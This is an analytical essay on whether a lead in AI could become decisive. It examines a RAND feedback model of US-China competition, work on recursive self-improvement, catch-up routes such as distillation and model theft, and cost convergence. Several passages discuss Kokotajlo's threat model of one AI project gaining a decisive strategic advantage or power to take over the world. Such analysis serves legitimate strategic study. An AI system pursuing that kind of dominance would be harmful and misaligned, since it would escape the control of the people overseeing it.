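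Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the first race and a much weaker position in the others. American companies do well in software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is developing factories that run without workers. Close ties between China's civilian companies and its military also help the country turn commercial technology into military equipment. China offers poorer countries subsidised infrastructure and AI that is good enough for most purposes.

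Kahl develops the argument in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). The United States has far more computing power, but its best models are only marginally better than China's at drafting text, translating documents or writing routine code. Kahl therefore thinks the most plausible outcome is an uneven balance between two AI powers, with the United States leading in advanced AI services and China in cheap models and AI for machines and factories.

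RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly distinguishes a sprint to AGI from a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and recommends that the United States prepare for the marathon. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, is also sceptical of a decisive advantage. He thinks the United States needs to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, or China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint.

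China has made adoption an explicit goal. In August 2025 its State Council published an "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure only adoption, so a phone with an AI assistant that its owner rarely opens could count towards them without making anyone more productive.

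The plan also does not prove that China's leaders think a lead in capability is worth little. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it has good reason to concentrate on using the AI it has. Its government can promote adoption while its companies try to build the best models in the world.

### Whether AI could do the slow work itself

Much of the work that slows adoption is cognitive, such as writing software that connects a model to a company's records, redesigning production lines and teaching staff new procedures. AGI could by definition do essentially all of this work, whereas people had to redesign factories themselves to use electricity.

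AI may also speed up invention. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) find that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", as the microscope was. They also warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. But if AI helps produce the complementary inventions that earlier technologies had to wait for, past delays are a worse guide to how long economies will take to absorb it.

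A lead could be worth much more if AI speeds up the spread of technology. Suppose a technology normally takes 40 years to spread, and AI does 90% of the necessary work almost instantly. If the rest proceeds at the old pace, it takes four years. A one-year lead is then a quarter of the period instead of a fortieth, and rivals have much less time to catch up before the gains arrive.

The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* grants that tests don't always measure usefulness and that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change what it means to be human, perhaps more than any earlier technology has.

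Kapoor and colleagues reply that people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle often ignore organisations, regulation and politics. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If discovery took three years and trials took seven, instant discovery would shorten the process only from ten years to seven.

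They don't treat such delays as fixed. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators might change their procedures. This makes their position more reasonable, but it also partly supports the critics, because if good policy can remove much of the delay, a determined government might remove it quickly and gain more from a lead in AI than a cautious one would.

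Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current AI can do all the work. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The result gives reason to doubt that AI can already run research alone, but AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and judge the results.

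Their reply is strongest where the use of AI depends on waiting for a patient to respond to treatment, a court to rule or a regulator to give approval. It is weaker where one organisation controls the whole process and can check the results itself. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, and a hacking team can use one in its operations just as quickly. Wartime governments can also waive approvals that would take years in peacetime. People who expect a lead to be decisive rely most on these areas, so slow adoption in hospitals and offices only partly answers their argument.

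### Large gaps without better AI

Even if small leads in AI bring only small advantages, countries with equally capable AI can differ greatly in output because some use it more than others. Suppose two countries with equal output have identical AI that makes people 50% more productive at the tasks they use it for. If one uses it for 60% of its work and the other for 10%, output rises by 30% in the first and 5% in the second, which puts the first about 24% ahead.

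Such a gap could last for decades. Ding and Dafoe disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps because private companies develop them and they spread easily. Just as buying one electric generator did not electrify an army, downloading a model does not give a country the engineers, data centres and procedures to use it throughout its armed forces. Countries without these may stay behind even if they can obtain the best AI for free.

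People who agree that adoption matters most still disagree about which country will adopt AI best. Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to develop the necessary skills, because it was more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists spread throughout its economy. Kahl and Mitre are more worried about China's strength in manufacturing. Both could be right, since a country can be good at using AI in offices but bad at using it in factories.

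## The view that the answer depends on feedback

Some people think an AI lead could either grow, as those who expect dominance believe, or fade, as those who expect proportional returns believe. In their view, the outcome depends on whether forces that widen a lead, such as profits that pay for more chips, outweigh forces that close it, such as copying.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which the economist Tobias Sytsma published in February 2026, turns this view into a mathematical model. Sytsma calls an economic advantage of any size decisive if it reinforces itself and the follower can't stop it. A country only 5% richer than its rival could therefore have a decisive advantage, while a country three times as rich would not have one if the gap were shrinking.

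The idea is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because it concerns income rather than force. Sytsma builds partly on Tom Davidson's argument that faster growth alone could make one country dominant, but leaves open whether a much richer country could turn its wealth into military or political control.

### Two blocs and the gaps between them

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

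- technology (*x*): how productive each unit of labour is, human or AI
- deployment (*z*): how much AI labour each economy adds to its human labour
- hardware (*h*): how much AI each economy has the chips, data centres and power to run
- income (*y*): output per person

Sytsma assumes that AGI can do any job a person can, so an economy's workforce is its people plus its AI. Suppose one AI agent does as much work as one person. If the leader runs one agent per person and the follower runs one for every two people, the leader has 2 units of labour per person, a third more than the follower's 1.5. If the leader's technology is also 20% better, its income per person is 1.6 times the follower's (1.2 × 1.33).

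That calculation assumes investors quickly supply the extra buildings and machines that a more productive workforce can use. Sytsma also runs a version in which investors supply them slowly. Capital accounts for 30% of output in the model, so a new advantage at first brings only about 70% of its eventual effect on income.

The equations use natural logarithms of the ratios between the two economies, which turns multiplication into addition. If Δ is a log gap, then Δy = Δx + Δz when capital adjusts quickly. A log gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, 0.69 means it is twice as rich, and 4.6 means it is 100 times as rich. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes four times as rich, and sixteen times as rich after a second doubling.

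### The three equations

Sytsma describes how the gaps change each year as follows:

yearly change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
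| λx | How a technology lead changes on its own: negative if it fades, positive if it reinforces itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How a deployment lead changes on its own | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How a hardware lead changes on its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the experience of running more AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
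| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, means that copying and catch-up research alone would halve a technology lead in about five years. The first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh because a country learns only from the AI it runs, and its hardware limits how much it can run.

The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. Sytsma based λz on how quickly smartphones spread and λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output on AI infrastructure. The lower end is close to what the world now spends on cloud computing, and the upper end would amount to a wartime mobilisation. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

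### When a lead grows and when it fades

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedbacks remain. If hardware is ample, the gaps in technology and deployment depend only on each other:

yearly change in Δx = λx Δx + β Δz

yearly change in Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz

After a while, both gaps change at the same percentage rate, *g*. The yearly changes are then *g*Δx and *g*Δz, and rearranging gives

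(*g* − λx) Δx = β Δz

(*g* − λz) Δz = ρ Δx

Multiplying these two lines together and cancelling Δx and Δz leaves

(*g* − λx)(*g* − λz) = βρ

This equation has two solutions for *g*, which add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. Every lead fades if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product. So a lead grows if

λx + λz > 0, or βρ > λxλz.

The test on the sum detects technology that reinforces itself strongly enough to outweigh the fading of the deployment lead. The test on the product detects what RAND calls a *development flywheel*, in which better AI gets more use, and more use produces experience that makes the AI better. A flywheel can widen a lead even if rivals copy the technology, as long as the loop is stronger than the copying.

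In RAND's ranges, λz is always negative, and βρ cannot be negative. If technology reinforces itself even weakly, λx is positive and λxλz is negative. λxλz is then less than βρ, so the lead grows.

Hardware becomes scarce in the model when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. The leader then learns only from the AI its chips can run, so Δh replaces Δz:

yearly change in Δx = λx Δx + β Δh

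yearly change in Δh = μ (Δx + Δh) + λh Δh

The same steps show that a lead grows if

βμ > λx (λh + μ), or λx + λh + μ > 0.

The feedback loop now depends on money. The leader spends its higher income on chips and uses them to run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the follower has less money to overcome the same shortage.

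None of these tests depends on the size of the lead. If feedback is strong enough to cross the threshold, a 1% lead and a 50% lead both grow; otherwise, both fade. This differs from a level threshold, where a country must first reach some capability, and from a gap threshold, where it must get far enough ahead. Two countries could be almost equal when feedback is already strong enough that one will pull away.

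### One set of numbers on both sides of the threshold

RAND illustrates the model with several made-up cases. In one, which it calls a "stable gap", leads in technology, deployment and hardware each fade by 15% a year on their own (all three λs are −0.15), β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

With ample hardware, βρ is 0.08, which exceeds λxλz at 0.0225, so the lead grows. Solving for *g* gives about 13% a year, so the log gap doubles roughly every five years. A leader that started 10% richer than the follower would be nearly four times as rich after 20 years.

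With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the lead fades, but only by about 2% a year, with a half-life of just over 30 years. A 10% lead would still be about 6% after two decades.

Only the scarce-hardware result applies for long. On the growing path, the leader's hardware lead would be only about 30% as large as its deployment lead, so the leader would soon run short of chips and its lead would begin to fade. That is presumably why RAND calls the gap stable, although "very slowly closing" would be more accurate.

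A small change would reverse the outcome. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065, because the leader put a bit more of its extra income into data centres, βμ would be 0.013, slightly above λx(λh + μ) at about 0.0128, so the lead would grow, although extremely slowly at first. Nobody can currently measure these numbers precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

The equations also show how wider use of AI can eventually outweigh better models. With the same values and ample hardware, if one country has 10% better technology and the other has 20% more labour because it uses AI more widely, the second eventually overtakes the first in technology too, because it learns more from experience. RAND suggests that China might gain an advantage this way, without the best models, through its ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. The simulations don't test this, because the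 same bloc always gets the head start in technology, deployment and hardware.

### What the simulations found

Since the true values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time picking values at random from the ranges in the table. The simulations covered 20 years, and the leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded.

With φ at 0.5, a three-month head start would make the leader's technology about 13% better, and a one-year head start would make it about 65% better. At the top of the range, a two-year head start would make it about seven times as good.

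The lead faded in about 20% of runs. In the rest it grew, and in many of them the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower by year 20:

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but the share of runs in which the lead faded stayed between 20% and 24%. This small change is expected because the tests don't include the head start. Slow investment likewise delays a growing gap but doesn't usually reverse it.

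A 100-fold gap in income is hard to imagine between two large countries. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire output. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster on average.

In the other runs where the lead grew, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average, which requires an advantage of about 1.3 percentage points in annual growth. So passing the feedback threshold does not by itself mean dominance within 20 years. The outcome also depends heavily on how far the feedbacks exceed the threshold.

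Lowering the threshold from a 100-fold gap to a 50-fold gap would have added only about one percentage point to the share of runs that passed it, which RAND takes as a sign that the results are robust. But the increase is small partly because the log gap grows in proportion to its size. By the time a leader is 50 times as rich, the gap is widening so quickly that it usually reaches 100-fold soon afterwards.

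Self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) caused nearly all the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had it. Another 80 reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through a development flywheel alone. Flywheels are rare because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI tends to run out of hardware.

The two main routes also differ in speed. According to RAND's summary, the median run took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. A few runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

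### Whether a follower can act late

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

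| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

If technology reinforces itself, strong denial usually fails. When it fails, it delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial nearly always works if technology doesn't reinforce itself. RAND concludes that a follower needs to know why it is falling behind before it can choose a sensible response.

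The contrast holds in the model, but it partly reflects the size of the effect Sytsma assigned to each policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps growing. A policy that slowed the leader's research more, or helped the follower copy that research, might work much better.

It is also unclear how the follower could carry out full-stack denial, since restricting a rival's chips requires control over something the rival needs. The United States can restrict China's chips today because it and its allies control key parts of the supply chain, but the follower in these simulations has a fifth of the leader's income. Sytsma says the policies are simplified stand-ins and does not explain how such a country would enforce them.

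RAND also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but its results only partly support this. When technology reinforces itself, strong denial works about 25% of the time if it begins early and 12% if it begins at a fivefold gap. But without self-reinforcement, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap a stronger policy raises the success rate from 30% to 93%.

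The equations give a weaker reason to act early than RAND suggests. Even a fivefold lead starts to shrink if a policy pushes the feedbacks below the threshold, and even a tiny lead keeps growing if they stay above it. Early action helps in the simulations because a smaller gap takes longer to reach 100-fold, and the simulations end at year 20. In practice a follower might have better reasons to act early, such as having more money and more allies, but the model does not include them.

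### Why the shares are not probabilities

These results depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to test, so they don't show that an AI lead has a roughly even chance of becoming overwhelming. Sytsma picked λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs had a positive value, which assumes from the start that technology reinforces itself. The lead grows in every one of those runs. Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, and says that the results are not forecasts.

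The results are more useful when split by this assumption. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx did, or about 5%. Someone who accepted everything else in the model would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time if they gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance, and about 70% of the time if they gave it a 90% chance.

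RAND also applies the label "intelligence explosion" too broadly, using it for any run with a positive λx. At a λx of 0.01, the log gap in technology would take 69 years to double on its own, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The upper limit of 0.50 has a more technical problem. Sytsma derived it from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on how much automated research might speed up AI software progress. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or 1.4 log units a year. If automation made the leader's progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 units a year on its rival. Sytsma assumed that half of this would matter for the economy and that a quarter of the advantage would survive copying, which leaves about 0.53.

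But 0.53 is how much the gap would grow in a year, whereas λx is a growth rate relative to the existing gap. The two agree only when the log gap is about 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. For a leader 10% ahead, a λx of 0.5 widens the log gap by only about 0.05 a year, much less than the calculation implies. For a leader whose technology is 50 times as good, it widens the log gap by about 2 a year, far more than the calculation implies. The simulations probably make small leads grow too slowly and huge leads too fast, compared with the estimate they rely on.

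### People, trade and allies

In the model, AI is assumed to be a perfect substitute for human labour. RAND finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible without this assumption, but the effect of a lead then depends on how much of the work AI does. If AI and human labour contribute equally to output, a 10% lead in deployment adds only about 5% to effective labour. The effect approaches the full 10% as AI comes to do most of the work.

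That reassurance holds only if AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If some essential work still needs people, adding more AI eventually stops helping, as adding cooks would in a restaurant with only one waiter. If the same kind of formula allowed much less substitution, a 10% lead in deployment could add only 1% to effective labour when AI is abundant. RAND's calculation does not include this case. Since deployment is part of both the flywheel and the hardware loop, such a bottleneck could stop either from widening the income gap.

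Trade is missing too. A follower could rent the leader's AI, buy cheaper AI-made goods, or sell the leader minerals and machinery. Each would raise the follower's income without improving its own technology. Trade might also make the follower less keen to build its own AI, as RAND acknowledges, so it could narrow the gap in living standards while widening the gap in capability.

The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out third countries too. Several countries falling behind might pool their chips and research, or a leader might strengthen its position by gaining allies. The model also assumes that the leader stays in control of its AI.

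### Feedbacks that change

The 100-fold gaps result mostly from assuming that the feedbacks never weaken. If the log gap grows by 14% a year, a leader twice as rich as its rival grows about 10 percentage points a year faster. By the time the leader is 100 times as rich, its income relative to its rival's is nearly doubling every year. An economy would probably run into shortages of energy, land or something else long before that.

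In a footnote, RAND considers an alternative in which catch-up could become stronger as the gap grows, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. The gap would then eventually stop growing. RAND expects it to settle at a "very large, but finite" size, but that depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens.

Suppose a technology lead initially grows by 10% a year, and this rate falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of log gap. The lead stops growing when the log gap reaches 2, with the leader's technology about seven times as good. If the rate falls by 20 percentage points per unit instead, the lead stops growing at 0.5, when the leader's technology is only 65% better. Both leads start past the feedback threshold, but the first ends in near dominance and the second in a large but ordinary advantage.

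There is a little evidence on how catch-up works in AI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with the ones they replaced and finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. But after accounting for the old model's own weakness, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival leads to a stronger new model. Developers may catch up because it is easier to improve where they are weak, rather than because they learn more from a rival that is further ahead.

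This also doesn't show that catch-up becomes stronger in the way RAND's footnote requires. Followers who always close the same share of the gap, as they do by borrowing ideas in Gan's model, already gain more ground when the gap is large. For catch-up to stop a growing lead, that share would have to rise.

Feedback can also weaken because research gets harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next round, and below 1 its effects die away. As in RAND's model, the threshold is not a particular level of AI capability.

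In Burtsev's model, the ratio can rise above 1 and later fall below it as researchers use up the easier discoveries. In one illustrative scenario, the ratio exceeds 1 only temporarily, but AGI still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24. A country that benefited from such a period before its rival might build a large lead, though the lead would not grow forever.

### Faster progress without a growing lead

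Feedback that speeds up AI progress does not necessarily widen a lead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when the percentage rate of AI progress would keep rising without more people or chips. They conclude that this would happen if a 1% improvement in AI methods sped up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, counting all routes together. They estimate that the feedback is still too weak for this but getting stronger.

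The same condition determines whether a lead grows between two laboratories that learn nothing from each other. If the effect is 1.2%, a laboratory whose methods are twice as efficient as its rival's improves them about 15% faster, and its lead widens. If the effect is 0.8%, it improves them about 13% more slowly, and its rival gains on it even without copying.

Copying increases the feedback effect needed for the lead to grow. If methods improve by 1.4 log units a year and copying closes 20% of the gap each year, the effect has to be more than about 1.14%. Between 1% and 1.14%, AI progress accelerates for everyone while the leader's advantage shrinks.

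Burtsev shows that sharing can even cause the acceleration. A group of developers can be above the threshold together when none is above it alone, because each one's improvements help the others. Suppose two laboratories each get a feedback of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Their shared progress grows, because it is multiplied by 1.1 in each round of development. Any difference between them is multiplied by only 0.3, so a lead of 10 points falls to 3 after one round and about 1 after two.

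## Whether AI leads widen or shrink as progress speeds up

When AI progress speeds up for everyone, a leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in months shrinks. These two kinds of lead are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could gain the power to take over the world even if progress were gradual, and put the chance at 30% or more. He later withdrew a key step in the argument after realising that he had confused the two.

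Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's suggestion that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that in the industrial era a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years, or even four months, should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

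Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. It can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own, so it only has to keep more secrets than any other project. For example, if the world shares 1,000 ideas, a project with 50 secret ones is ahead of a rival with 20, even if it found none of the 1,000 itself. He expected the secrets to last, because spies and disloyal employees would not become 10 to 100 times as effective. He also thought investors would support a company for years while it kept its best technology off the market.

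### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A three-year lead does not necessarily stay three years long when progress speeds up. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the field finds 100 ideas a year. Its rivals then need three years to reach its current position. If the field starts to find 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of only about four months. To keep a three-year lead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

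Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars speeding up on the slip road to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. The comparison fits projects that rely entirely on their own ideas. If most new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

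For example, suppose 900 of the 1,000 new ideas each year are public, and the leader finds the other 100 and keeps them secret. After three years, its stock of secrets has doubled from 300 to 600. But its rival gains 900 public ideas a year, so the rival is eight months behind, compared with three years before the speed-up.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of faster progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive lead was likely if a single company did about 30% of the important research at the start. In his example, a leader that found 300 of each year's 1,000 ideas and kept them secret would have 1,200 secrets after three years and be about 21 months ahead.

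### Which kind of lead matters

One reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In that case faster progress doesn't hurt the leader, because it leaves the leader with more ideas that its rivals lack. The value of those extra ideas depends on whether their effects multiply or add. If each idea makes AI 1% more efficient, 300 extra ideas make the leader's AI about 20 times as efficient as a rival's, however many ideas both sides share. If each idea adds a fixed amount instead, 300 extra ideas are a 30% lead over a rival with 1,000 ideas, but only a 3% lead over a rival with 10,000.

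AI research has looked more like the first case, since its efficiency has kept doubling. But a leader also needs time to use what it knows. Four months with AI 20 times as efficient as a rival's could help a hacking team enormously, but a shipyard would hardly have started building by the time the rival caught up.

Christiano doubted that a company could become dominant by hoarding its ideas. A company needs chips, energy and other firms' inventions, and it pays for them by selling its own products. If it stopped selling, it would soon have less to spend on research than competitors that kept selling. But he said it wouldn't be crazy to think a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. A large country can trade within its own borders while keeping technology from its rivals, and it can tax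 the rest of the economy to pay for secret research. The case for a decisive lead is therefore stronger for the United States or China than for any of their companies.

### How automated research could widen a lead

A company whose AI does most of its research depends less on public ideas, so the wind in Kokotajlo's example matters less. In the 2025 work that RAND's model draws on, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether such research would keep speeding up or slow down. Better AI software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

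The outcome depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Call this number *r*. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes six months:

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 11% less time than the one before | 19% more time than the one before |
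| Length of the tenth doubling | About 2 months | More than 2 years |
| What a six-month lead is worth at the end of the tenth doubling | AI about 6 times as efficient | AI about 16% more efficient |

A six-month lead amounts to a factor of two in capability during the first doubling. The follower in this example copies nothing and stays exactly six months behind in both columns, but the capability gap grows in one column and shrinks in the other.

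Eth and Davidson thought the evidence suggested that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The main criticism, which James Bradbury made against Aschenbrenner, is that research needs chips to run experiments as well as researchers to plan them. If twice as many AI researchers on the same chips get only 41% more done, *r* has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to speed up. It is hard to estimate from past data how much a shortage of chips slows research, because laboratories hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time.

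Training also takes time. If a laboratory needs three months to train each new model, it can't complete a cycle of improvement every two months unless it finds a way to train faster or improve a model without retraining it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much faster the work went. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at the old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead,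 or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

This speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one Aschenbrenner imagined. But the share rose very quickly, and further increases add more speed as it approaches 100%. By the same arithmetic, going from 26% to 50% would raise the pace from 1.35 to 2 times the old one, and going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 to 20 times.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. This reliance on algorithms makes an AI lead look less secure, because a rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a data centre. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI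 research. A country with more chips may therefore get ahead by running more experiments, even if it doesn't train much larger models.

New algorithms may also help large developers more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many recent advances bring larger efficiency gains to developers that use more computing power. If a method makes a small training run twice as efficient and a large one ten times as efficient, publishing it widens the gap between small and large developers.

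Popular products could widen leads too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may be able to train them directly on user feedback, which would be hard with models that people download and run themselves. Sales also pay for more research and chips. Both advantages require the company to keep selling its models, which gives rivals a chance to learn from them.

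### How rivals catch up

A follower can catch up in several ways without making the same discoveries itself.

| Route | What the follower gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | New methods | The leader can stop publishing |
| Open-weight models | A finished model to run and modify | The leader can keep its best models closed |
| Distillation | Many of a stronger model's skills | The follower needs the model's outputs |
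| Theft of a model | The model itself | The follower still needs chips to run it and methods to improve it |
| Staff who change jobs | Methods and practical experience | Contracts, visas and security rules |
| Falling costs | Older capabilities for less money | The leader may have moved on |

Distillation is particularly useful to a follower because the leader has already done the expensive part. A laboratory may spend huge amounts on trial and error to teach a model to solve hard problems. A rival can then put many similar problems to the model and train its own to produce the same kind of answer. This works while the leader sells access to its models, but a rival would have to break in to distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

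Stealing a model could close a gap overnight, but the gap reopens if the thief can't improve the model as fast as its owner. As Kokotajlo notes, Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union took four more years to build its first bomb. Stolen code and notes likewise take time to understand. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a thief who spends three months learning to use the stolen material falls behind by up to 30 months of progress at the old pace.

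A leader can slow most of these routes, but doing so has drawbacks. Refusing to sell its best model would prevent distillation but cost it revenue, and strict security makes it harder for its own researchers to work together. Cheaper chips and public research would still help its rivals.

### Why cheap models might catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models with small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending exponentially. In the paper's main example, two developers each start with $1,000 for training. The "meek" developer's budget stays the same, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year.

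The model measures performance by how badly an AI predicts text. If *C* is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, then

prediction error = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is the error that remains however much computing power a developer uses, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest shrinks as *C* grows, but halving it takes nearly 90 times as much computing power.

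Both developers benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. The equation gives these results:

| Year | Leader's training budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
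| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. After that, the leader is so close to the minimum error that it can improve little further, while the meek developer is still improving quickly. Under an older estimate of how computing power reduces error, the gap peaks after about ten years, so the leader could stay well ahead for a long time before the gap closed.

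This result depends on the leader sharing its algorithms. If secrecy halves how often the meek developer's algorithms double in efficiency, they improve only 1.7-fold a year. The gap then peaks at about 0.34 instead of 0.20, and it is still 0.21 after ten years. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three original authors, accept that secrecy could greatly slow convergence, but they still expect it eventually on any measure with a ceiling, as long as some progress is shared.

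The choice of measure matters even more. Accuracy at predicting ordinary text has a natural limit, but skill at finding new mathematics or outwitting an opponent may not. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to AI trained on its own experiments or on synthetic data, and laboratories now rely heavily on such training. They also point out that a small difference in overall error can hide a large difference in skill. Very little ordinary text contains arithmetic, so a model that can't add might predict it nearly as well as one that can.

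Their own data give the argument mixed support. On a general knowledge test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens rapidly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. But the gap seemed steady or growing when they compared models by size, a rough substitute for training cost. The argument is therefore stronger for access to AI that someone else has trained than for the ability to train it.

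### The latest measured gaps

According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a similar lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on a set of tests that it had chosen in advance and that included private ones. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind American models.

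CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

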